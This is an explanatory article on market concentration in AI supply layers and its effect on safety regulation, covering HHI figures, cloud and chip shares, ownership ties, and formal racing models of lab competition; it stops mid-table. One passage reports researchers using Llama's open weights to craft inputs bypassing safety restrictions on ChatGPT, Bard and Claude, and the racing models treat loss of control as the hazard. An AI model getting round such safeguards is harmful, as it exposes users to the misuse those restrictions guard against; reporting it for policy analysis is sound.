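# Market concentration in AI development and the effectiveness of safety regulation

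## The layers of AI development and what makes safety regulation effective

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a small number of firms for its chips, data centres, leading models and most popular products. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, or of an input that others need. Governments have begun to write AI safety rules that aim to prevent serious harm from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, and market concentration affects whether these rules work. Regulators can watch a few companies more easily than thousands, but a few very large companies may also be able to sway the people who write the rules, and a fault in one of their products can reach many users on the same day.

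### From chip to user

AI development has four layers, or stages of supply: compute (the chips, data centres and power that train and run models), data, models, and deployment. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023 and offered to the public through its chatbot ChatGPT, went through all four.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, traces ChatGPT's compute back through its suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon and sells them for up to $200 million each. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses such machines to make processors designed by the American firm Nvidia. Microsoft runs these processors in the data centres of Azure, its cloud business, which hosted OpenAI's model.

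A developer also needs training data, including text and examples that people write and label. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI had relied on Scale AI to produce and label training data. Scale AI did similar work for Microsoft, Google and Meta, so four competitors shared a supplier.

Training uses compute and data to produce a model, which is a very large file of numbers called parameters. OpenAI kept GPT-4's parameters private and let other companies query the model through a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model.

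Deployment is the last step. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is using OpenAI's own application, but many people reach a developer's models through another company. According to documents that Cen and colleagues collected, IBM rents OpenAI models for its clients, and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, gets access to them through a Microsoft Azure licence.

Other writers divide the stack differently. *An Antimonopoly Approach* separates chips from cloud computing and includes data in the model layer, while *Public AI*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, has separate layers for compute, data and models, with applications on top. These differences matter little as long as the analyst uses one scheme consistently. A straight line from chip to user is a simplification, because developers also train models on users' conversations, and one company can be another's supplier, investor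 and rival.

No public register lists these connections, so Cen and colleagues compiled their own list. They ran monthly web searches on 36 large model providers and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company posts. They checked 50 of the results by hand: 45 were right in every field, four had sources the team could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. The method cannot find private deals and covers large developers best, and some of the links it recorded have since lapsed. A regulator trying to map these dependencies would start from much the same position unless it could demand contracts.

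### Measuring concentration within a layer

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. For example, a hypothetical market in which four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent has an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

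The index is close to zero when there are many small firms and 10,000 when there is only one. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, and here the largest firm accounts for more than half of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 here.

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, as the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* explains. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667. Above 1,800, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points, though the companies may try to rebut the presumption. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the two smallest firms in the invented market merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, to 3,400.

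The threshold is a policy choice. It was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when it rose to 2,500, and it came back down in 2023. The second Trump administration decided to keep the 2023 guidelines, according to Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026).

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) depends on how the market is defined. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated it for each stage of supply from minerals to models. The model layer scores around 500 when the organisations that produce frontier models are counted separately, but more than 5,000 when they are grouped by country. Both figures are correct. The low one suggests plenty of commercial rivalry, and the high one suggests that two governments, in Washington and Beijing, have authority over nearly all the developers. The second figure may be more useful for safety regulation. Akimitsu also notes that economists warn against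 inferring market power directly from the index, since a firm may have grown large by being better. The index also doesn't measure whether safety inspectors could get access to developers.

### Control across layers, and over what AI systems do

An index for a single layer also does not show whether a firm operates in several. Suppose the firm with 10 per cent of the hypothetical market belongs to the cloud company from which the other three rent their computers. The HHI is still 3,000, but the cloud company can raise the other three firms' costs or refuse to serve them. Economists call owning or controlling several layers "vertical integration" and denying rivals an input they need "foreclosure".

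Control can also be partial. Amazon, which owns the largest cloud business, agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in the model developer Anthropic, starting with $1.25 billion for a minority stake. Control doesn't always require a purchase, either. Microsoft hired almost all the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection, including its chief executive, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Companies often don't have to notify the authorities of such a deal because no shares or productive assets change hands, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The British authority reviewed and cleared the Inflection deal, while the European Commission took no decision because it lacked jurisdiction.

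The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates concentration of control over what AI systems do from concentration in developing models and in providing them as a service. A few companies might build all the models and run all the servers while millions of customers decide what tasks the models perform. A commenter objected that whoever develops or hosts the models can cut everyone else off, so control over what the models do follows from developing or hosting them. The author compared AI services to rented servers. Amazon has the final say over its machines in a conflict, but it needs its customers' money and mostly leaves them alone.

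Everyday control of AI may be widely spread while the host keeps emergency control, the power to switch a service off or refuse a kind of request. Regulators therefore have to consider millions of customers when they address misuse, but they need to reach the host when they want a dangerous system stopped immediately. For an open-weight model that people run on their own machines, there may be no such host to contact.

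### Five conditions for effective regulation

Whether safety regulation is effective is too broad a question to test directly, but it can be split into five conditions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

1. The regulator can see the activity. It knows who trains and runs the most capable systems, and it can check what those companies report. A regulator that learns of a serious incident from a newspaper has failed here.
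2. The rule reaches everyone who matters. A law may bind every large American developer and still miss an equally capable model from abroad, or one from a company just too small for the law to cover.
3. The regulator can impose a cost that changes behaviour. Some companies will treat a fine as a business expense; few can ignore the loss of their chips. The evidence to look for is a difference in what firms do before and after a rule takes effect.
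4. The regulator stays independent of the firms. Regulatory capture, the bending of regulation towards the interests of the regulated, is hard to observe directly, though it can leave traces in lobbying records and in successive drafts of a law.
5. Safety does not depend on one safeguard holding. If a company's filter fails, or an auditor misses something, another barrier still stands between the fault and the harm.

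Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. For example, a regulator that sees everything developers do still cannot enforce its rules if it cannot punish violations.

### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that concentration helps regulation, because having few firms makes the first three conditions easier to meet. Britain's Labour Party seems to have reasoned similarly when it promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, a pledge that *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) discusses. The case is strongest for compute. Akimitsu repeats Sastry and colleagues' 2024 argument that compute is unusually governable because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny access to it, and because very few companies produce it. Being able to detect and count compute helps meet the first condition, and being able to deny access to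 it helps meet the third.

Akimitsu's analysis shows why cutting off an input matters more than raising its price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. For an input that makes up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a 10 per cent price rise adds only 0.01 per cent to the cost of the chip. But if the supply stops, nobody can make the chip at any price. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few suppliers that they control everyone else's access. A government with authority over a chokepoint can make a much stronger threat than a tax or a fine.

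The second hypothesis is that concentration makes regulation fragile because it damages the last two conditions. On independence, Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a dominant firm has both the money and the incentive to seek political influence, which then protects its market position. *An Antimonopoly Approach* adds that a few AI companies could influence both politicians and what the public reads. These arguments concern incentives and don't show how often firms succeed in gaining influence.

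On the fifth condition, *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives a small example. A tool that reads scanned documents feeds a tool that extracts text, which feeds a tool that predicts the quality of job candidates, which feeds a hiring product. An error in the document reader can reach the hiring product, whose buyer may never have heard of the firm that caused it. If many hiring products depend on the same document reader, they can all fail together. This is an example of correlated failure, in which many users or systems fail at once because they share a model or supplier. *From Turing to Tomorrow* compares the danger with that of the largest banks, and calls its own argument on this point "more speculative".

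The two hypotheses imply opposite policies, but they concern different conditions, and each can hold at a different layer. Chips are physical goods made in few factories, which helps a government track and withhold them. If a chip supplier fails, new chips stop arriving but those already in data centres keep working, so the damage is serious but slow. At the deployment layer, a bad update to a popular model can change the behaviour of thousands of products within hours, and the fifth condition matters most there. Data is harder for a regulator to control than chips, since much of it is text that anyone can copy.

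Models are the difficult case because both hypotheses can apply to the same companies. When there are only a few frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, they are easy to supervise but also well placed to lobby the regulator. Once one of them publishes a model's parameters, the regulator can no longer tell from the number of developers how many people can run the model.

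The first hypothesis needs two further qualifications. Having few firms helps a government only if it has authority over them, and Akimitsu finds that the most concentrated stages of supply are largely under foreign or state control, beyond the reach of merger review. A regulator may also hesitate to shut down a company that hospitals and ministries depend on, in which case concentration weakens the third condition instead of strengthening it.

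### The tools

Regulators and their advisers repeatedly turn to the same few instruments. A compute threshold applies a legal duty to any model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. In an audit, an outside examiner checks a developer's models, records or safety procedures. A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful without the regulator's permission, which the regulator can withdraw. Export controls let a government decide which goods may leave the country and who may receive them. In 2023, China imposed them on gallium, a metal that chipmakers need and that comes almost entirely from China. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act also forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition.

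Competition law is the obvious remedy for a market with too few firms, but it may also deter those firms from cooperating on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern within the leading developers that working with competitors would bring antitrust scrutiny, even when the purpose is to avoid a race in which each company cuts back on safety to release the next product first. The paper recommends that governments create specific mechanisms for developers to work together without undermining the aims of competition policy.

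## How concentrated each layer is, and how fast capability spreads

The most recent market shares in AI supply are for cloud computing. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports them, using data from the market analysts Synergy Research Group. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated who owned AI chips up to the end of 2025. The figures for chip design, models and chatbots are mostly older. Korinek and Vipra (2024) collected many of them in *Concentrating Intelligence*, as did Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

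| Stage of supply | Newest share or count | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia: over 90% of specialised AI chips | 2023–24 | Gambacorta and Shreeti |
| Chip fabrication | Close to one supplier (TSMC); no separate share for AI chips | 2024 | Korinek and Vipra |
| Lithography machines | Close to one supplier (ASML) | 2024 | Korinek and Vipra |
| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: 71% together | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
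| Cloud services | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | July–September 2026 | TelecomTV |
| Training data and data licences | No reliable share | – | – |
| Data labelling | No reliable share | – | – |
| Models | Over 300 models, but only a handful of leading developers | 2024 | Gambacorta and Shreeti |
| Chatbot users | ChatGPT: 60% | 2024 | Gambacorta and Shreeti |
| Spending on generative AI | OpenAI 39%, Microsoft 30%, Google 7% | End of 2023 | Korinek and Vipra |

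### Chips and cloud

Nvidia's share depends on what counts as an AI chip. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most developers use. That figure leaves out Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are not GPUs but do the same work. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's share. Google's own chips therefore make up roughly 19 per cent of the total (0.25 × 0.75), and Nvidia supplied at most about 81 per cent. Nvidia is still far ahead, but a government that tracked only its sales would miss nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute in TPUs alone, as well as the chips designed by Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which Epoch AI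 also counts.

Korinek and Vipra describe several companies further up the supply chain as near-monopolists in their own functions, including chip fabrication and the equipment for it. TSMC and ASML are the obvious examples. A share of all chip sales would be a poor measure of their market power in AI, because it would count the chips in cars and washing machines along with advanced processors.

Cloud computing is less concentrated than its reputation suggests. The three largest shares contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists the next largest shares as 4 per cent each for Oracle and Alibaba, 3 for SpaceX, and 2 each for Anthropic and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, which together add 49 points. If no other firm has more than 4 per cent, the rest of the market adds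 at most 96, so the index is between about 1,340 and 1,440, well below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

The index also seems to be falling. A year earlier Amazon had 29 per cent, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, and those three shares alone contributed 1,410 points. The three companies' combined share depends somewhat on how the market is defined. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 63 per cent of the whole cloud market but 67 per cent of public cloud services, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026). Only about a third of the cloud market is AI-specific services, and Synergy does not appear to publish full shares for them.

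Ownership of AI chips, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies in the table owned 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent at the end of 2025. The estimate converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, based on its maximum speed at one kind of arithmetic, so it is only a rough guide to useful work. It also doesn't capture every owner. These figures differ from the cloud figures partly because the cloud figures measure revenue rather than chips owned. Meta owns many chips but uses them for its own products, so they don't appear in cloud revenue, and Google is third in cloud sales but first in AI compute.

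AI developers often train their models on chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's developer, 0.62 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies.

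These estimates are uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its chips between its own developers, its cloud customers and its other products. Vertical integration thus hides information that a regulator would want. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has directly disclosed its capacity over time in units of electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

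Five owners are few enough to inspect, but an inspector would also have to find out what each customer runs, so the 71 per cent figure doesn't prove that a regulator could use the concentration. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier laboratories, according to Epoch AI, although their share may grow a good deal within a few years. A rule that covered only the best-known developers would probably miss most of the hardware.

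### Data, models and users

There is no useful market share figure for training data because developers copy much of it from the public web without buying it, the licences they do buy are private contracts, and there is no common unit for comparing a newspaper archive with a million labelled images. Data labelling also lacks a useful figure. The overlap between Scale AI's customers suggests concentration, as does its list of investors, which includes Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Intel and AMD, but neither measures market share.

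Gambacorta and Shreeti judge data to be less concentrated than chips or cloud, though shifting towards the largest firms. Public text is running short, while Google, Meta and Microsoft can train on material from Gmail, Facebook and LinkedIn that nobody else has. Website owners are also restricting access. A survey cited by Korinek and Vipra found that 79 per cent of American news sites, and about half of those across ten rich countries, blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. Anyone who copied the web before 2023 has material that a newcomer may now have to pay for.

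Counts of models, by contrast, make the market look less concentrated than it is. More than 300 foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses) were on the market in 2024, but only a handful of firms produced the best ones. Epoch AI's list of five frontier developers is a reasonable working list, although it leaves out every Chinese company. Each firm's share of the compute used by the five gives a concentration index of about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 firms of equal size. The five don't make up a real market, but the index does show that none of them dwarfed the others in compute at the end of 2025.

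At the deployment layer, measured concentration depends on whether the analyst counts sellers or the models behind them. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products took 39 per cent of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's took 30 per cent, and both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 series. Counted as separate sellers, they contribute 39² + 30² = 2,421 points to the index. Counted as one model, they contribute 69² = 4,761. A competition authority might prefer the first figure, but the second is the right one for correlated failure, because a fault in GPT-4 would have reached the customers of both companies. These shares are nearly three years old, and there is no equally complete breakdown for 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI now has around one billion users, but this does not show its share of spending.

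### Why the layers concentrate

The main reason is the cost structure. Korinek and Vipra distinguish the high fixed cost of pre-training, which produces the basic model, from the smaller fixed cost of fine-tuning it for a particular use and the low cost of answering each request. If F is the fixed cost, c the running cost per unit and Q the number of units sold, then

average cost = c + F / Q

Their paper supplies numbers for an illustration, though they come from two different models. The compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, and OpenAI charged $1 for every 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) that GPT-4o wrote, which was probably close to its running cost. With these figures, a developer that sells 13 million blocks of 100,000 tokens has an average cost of $11 per block, $1 for running the model and $10 for training it. One that sells 1.3 billion blocks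 has an average cost of $1.10. The smaller developer cannot match the larger one's price without losing money, even if its model is just as good.

Economies of scope add to concentration. One model can edit prose, check code and plan a holiday, so a company that has paid for pre-training can enter each new market at little extra cost. A specialist has to recover its own training costs from a single line of business, unless it adapts someone else's model.

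Fixed costs have also been rising. The discovery of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, made it less risky for developers to spend more. Spending on compute for frontier systems has grown about threefold a year over 15 years, according to research that Korinek and Vipra cite. Suppose that developers together earn $10 billion a year above their running costs and that each must spend $1 billion a year on training. The market can support ten of them. If earnings double and training costs triple each year, it can support six the following year and four the year after. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that it is uncertain whether earnings will grow more slowly than costs. Cheaper training methods would help smaller firms, and Gambacorta and Shreeti mention the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a possible sign of such methods.

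Chips and cloud have their own barriers. Nvidia bundles its GPUs with CUDA, the industry-standard software platform, so customers who switch to another company's chips may have to rewrite their programs. Cloud companies charge customers "egress fees" for moving their data out. Gambacorta and Shreeti call the combined effect a "cloud-model-data loop", in which a company with its own cloud and data can build better models, whose users generate more data for the next version.

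That loop may be weaker than it sounds. Both pairs of economists note that additional data can bring diminishing returns, in which case it helps a lagging firm more than it helps the leader. A ChatGPT user also gains little when someone else joins, unlike a member of a social network. Korinek and Vipra therefore don't think that one or two companies must end up controlling the market for AI models, as happened with search engines and social networks.

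They are more concerned about a feedback loop specific to AI. A developer with a better model can use it to write code and do research, and so build the next model sooner. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader's advantage grows with each generation. This would undo most of the signs of rivalry described below, and it would happen inside companies before it showed up in market shares.

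### Two opposite effects on safety

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of the analysis, describes one way competition harms safety and one way concentration does.

Competition can lead developers to skimp on safety research and release dangerous capabilities early to beat a rival. On this argument, a single responsible developer would be better than a race, because society would have time to understand the technology and write rules for it.

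Concentration can also speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, because a few firms with monopoly profits have more money for large training runs than many firms with thin margins. They can also use their buying power to secure chips and researchers on good terms.

The argument that monopoly profits are needed to fund fast growth fits the recent record poorly. In 2024 the leading developers charged prices that barely covered their running costs, according to observers whom Korinek and Vipra cite, so investors and rich parent companies paid for training. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 while it faced several close competitors, which shows that fast growth doesn't require a monopoly. A monopolist might have more money, but it would also have less reason to hurry.

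The argument about competition also has a practical difficulty, because someone has to pick the responsible developer. Vipra and Korinek point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they put safety first but took money from large technology companies that might not. They recommend that governments keep the market open to new entrants and regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra went further, writing that governments may have to give up some of the benefits of competition if AI comes to pose serious safety risks.

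### A changing lead and a measurable lag

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures how concentrated a market is at one moment. If two firms hold 60 and 40 per cent of the market, the index is 5,200, and it stays at 5,200 even if they swap places every year. A frontier can therefore be very concentrated and still highly contested.

This was roughly the position among developers in 2024. Korinek and Vipra used a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into scores by a method from chess. If model A scores Δ points more than model B, the probability that a user prefers A's answer is

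P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024 the leading developers' products were close substitutes for most purposes. OpenAI led with 1,340 points and Google was second with 1,303, which means that users would have preferred OpenAI's answer to Google's about 55 per cent of the time. Anthropic, in fourth place, was 54 points behind OpenAI, and users would have preferred OpenAI's answer to Anthropic's 58 per cent of the time.

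Anthropic briefly took first place in March 2024, Google took it in early August, and OpenAI was back on top by November, so the lead changed at least four times in the year. By November, sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of all competitors in September 2023. xAI, which Musk founded in March 2023, reached the top three within 17 months.

A regulator's list of firms to supervise therefore goes out of date quickly. Korinek and Vipra note that under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest online platforms, a company must meet the criteria for three years before the Commission designates it. A developer could be founded, reach the frontier and fall behind in that time. A rule that applies to any model above a compute threshold adjusts automatically, though it has other problems.

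The spread of capability to open-weight models needs a different measure. The gap in scores is how much worse the best open-weight model is today, and the time lag is how long ago closed models were at that level. The lag is more useful for safety because it indicates how long safeguards at a few closed developers can delay wider access to a capability. It is measured as the time between the date a closed model first reached a given score and the date an open-weight model first matched it.

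A rough calculation from the 2024 leaderboard puts Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 eight or nine months behind OpenAI's best model. Llama 3.1 scored 1,267, which is 73 points below OpenAI's leading model of September 2024 and 81 above the original GPT-4 of March 2023. OpenAI's best score therefore rose by 154 points in 18 months, or about 8.6 points a month, and at that rate a 73-point gain takes eight or nine months. The calculation assumes steady progress and uses only one open model, so a stronger one would have shortened the lag. It illustrates the lag in late 2024 and is not an estimate for 2026.

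Any single lag is also an average over many abilities, so a small lag in general ability doesn't establish a small lag in dangerous ability, or the reverse. People vote for answers they find helpful or well written, and an open model may be close behind on those qualities while much further behind at, for example, breaking into computer networks. To find the lag for cyberattacks, an evaluator has to give open and closed models the same hacking tasks and compare the dates on which each group first completes them. The result depends on the tasks, the computing time and tools each model gets, and whether the evaluator switches off the closed model's refusals.

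The lag between release dates understates how far ahead closed developers are, because they use their best models internally before releasing them. Some open models also learn from the outputs of closed ones. Vipra and Korinek give the example of Alpaca, an early open model trained this way. Because some open models depend on this copying, the lag could lengthen if the leading developers stopped offering their newest models to the public.

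Open models can also weaken the safeguards on closed models before matching them in capability. Vipra and Korinek cite researchers who used the published parameters of Meta's Llama to devise inputs that bypassed the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Supervising the three closed developers would not have prevented this, because the researchers used a fourth company's model.

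### Ownership across layers

Large technology companies supplied 67 per cent of the money that generative AI start-ups raised in 2023, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti. By late 2024 Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI, and Nvidia had also invested in it. Anthropic's backers included Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The pattern is similar in China, where Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in the developers Baichuan and Moonshot.

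Many of these investors also rent computing power to the developers they fund. Microsoft's investment originally made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Amazon invested in Anthropic on the condition that Anthropic use Amazon's cloud. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was building its own models, could use its position to strangle OpenAI. These ties have since loosened. Customers can now reach OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's, and Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic. Integration can also benefit customers, because a company that makes its own chips doesn't pay another firm's profit margin on them and may pass on some of the saving.

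SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, builds AI models in competition with Anthropic and Google and also rents data-centre capacity to both. It merged with xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In June it agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of the programming assistant Cursor, for $60 billion in its own shares. The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Cursor had relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The deal gave Anysphere access to SpaceX's chips, and the two companies have since released jointly built models.

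SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, proposing 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, and accused Musk's companies of breaking contracts before. It added that it normally relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure their products are safe at scale.

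OpenAI's withdrawal of its models from Cursor, a large product, probably had little direct effect. Cursor's chief executive said the models handled about 5 per cent of its users' traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, and users could still bring their own OpenAI account or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. But the withdrawal shows that a private company in one layer can restrict what a company in another layer offers. OpenAI acted on grounds that included compliance and safety, gave 11 weeks' notice, and needed no regulator's approval. Cursor was also a competitor's new subsidiary, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the decision was about safety.

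Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but the deal has not closed. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open-weight models and has more than 18 million registered developers. According to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and not to require anyone to use its chips. Hugging Face's chief executive turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before the agreement, and has called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

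NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports, citing two unnamed people, that by the end of October the Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Nvidia expects to close the purchase in the first half of 2027. The questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden and may not lead to a lawsuit. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have also looked at whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a start-up whose engineers Nvidia had hired.

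If the purchase goes ahead, Nvidia, the leading chip designer, will also control the most widely used platform for publishing open-weight models. That could give a government one company to contact when it wants a dangerous model taken down. Removal would have a limited effect, because people who had already downloaded the model would keep their copies and could post them elsewhere. Nvidia would also have a commercial reason to resist removals, since it sells the chips people use to run those models.

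## Formal models and an experiment on competition and safety

Vipra and Korinek argue that competition can make developers skimp on safety, but their argument doesn't establish how large the effect is or whether removing one competitor would reduce it. Several researchers have studied these questions with mathematical models of racing. A developer is racing when it moves faster or spends less on safety than it would if its rivals had to follow the same rule. Models cannot establish how real companies behave, but they show which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

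### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and can go faster by relaxing its safety precautions, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI race*. Relaxing precautions makes a disaster more likely, but the first team to finish gets a disproportionate share of the benefits, so each team has a reason to take some risk. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choices.

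The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* reports that, in equilibrium, extra teams and enmity between teams can each raise the risk of disaster. Enmity is how much worse a team considers a rival's victory than its own. As an invented example of why enmity matters, suppose a team has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely. If it cuts its precautions, its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, but a win then carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. The team scores its own safe win as 1 and a disaster as 0.

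If the team scores a rival's safe win as 0.9, being careful is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and cutting precautions is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.90, so the team stays careful. If it scores a rival's win as 0, being careful is worth 0.50 and cutting precautions is worth 0.63, so the team cuts them. The two cases differ only in the team's attitude to its rival.

Extra teams and enmity are especially dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill for winning. A team with a large lead in skill can keep its precautions, because a rival that drops its own still won't catch up. When the teams are nearly equal in skill, the least careful one may win. The leading developers of late 2024 looked nearly equal on the public leaderboard described above, but votes on chatbot answers are a poor guide to skill at building the next model.

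More surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about each other. This may be because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much caution it has to give up to win. A team that can't see its rivals has less reason to take that risk, because it might already be ahead. To regulate effectively, a regulator needs to see what developers are doing, but the developers don't need to see each other's work. On this model, confidential reports to a regulator would therefore be safer than public ones.

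### How long a lab will wait

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race between frontier developers, or labs. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months and is divided among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 per cent, and each lab chooses one share for capability research for the whole period.

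A lab that does more capability research finishes sooner, but it reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. The danger in the model is losing control of AI, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all of them. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not happened already. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of

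P = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11 per cent.

The central quantity is V, the value of a month, which is how much cumulative hazard would fall if every lab arrived a month later. A lab accepts another month of delay only if V is above some minimum, which Gan calls the lab's hurdle. A lab with a high hurdle is reluctant to slow down.

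An example with three equal labs shows where the hurdle comes from. At the end of the race, each lab has a business worth 1 whether or not it leads the market, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth 3. Each lab's stake is therefore 1 plus a one-third chance of winning 3, or 2 in expectation. The labs discount the future at 0.25 per cent a month, so finishing a month earlier gains a lab 0.25 per cent from being paid sooner.

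Gan assumes that each month of head start also multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by about 1.08, which raises its chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize worth 3, that increases a stake of 2 by 0.05, or 2.5 per cent. The total gain from arriving a month earlier is 2.75 per cent.

The lab compares this gain with the extra hazard. Because it is one of three labs, speeding up by a month on its own adds only a third of V. It keeps speeding up until V/3 equals 2.75 per cent, so its hurdle is 8.25 per cent a month.

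For any number of labs N, the gain from arriving a month earlier is r + k(N − 1)p/N, where r is the discount rate, k is the reward for arriving early and p is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The hazard a lab adds is V/N. Setting the two equal and multiplying by N gives

hurdle = Nr + k(N − 1)p

Both terms, Nr and k(N − 1)p, grow with the number of labs. The first grows because each lab counts a smaller fraction of the danger as its own, and the second because there are more rivals to take the prize from. If a common rule set one pace for every lab, no lab could improve its odds by hurrying, and the industry would count the whole danger. The hurdle would then be r, or 0.25 per cent a month.

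### Two, three and four labs

The prize's share of industry value, p, falls as the number of labs, N, rises, because each new lab brings a business of its own. With a prize worth 3 and businesses worth 1 each, p is 3/(3 + N). Gan sets k at 0.075 a month.

| Labs | p | Nr (% a month) | k(N − 1)p (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
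|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.50 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
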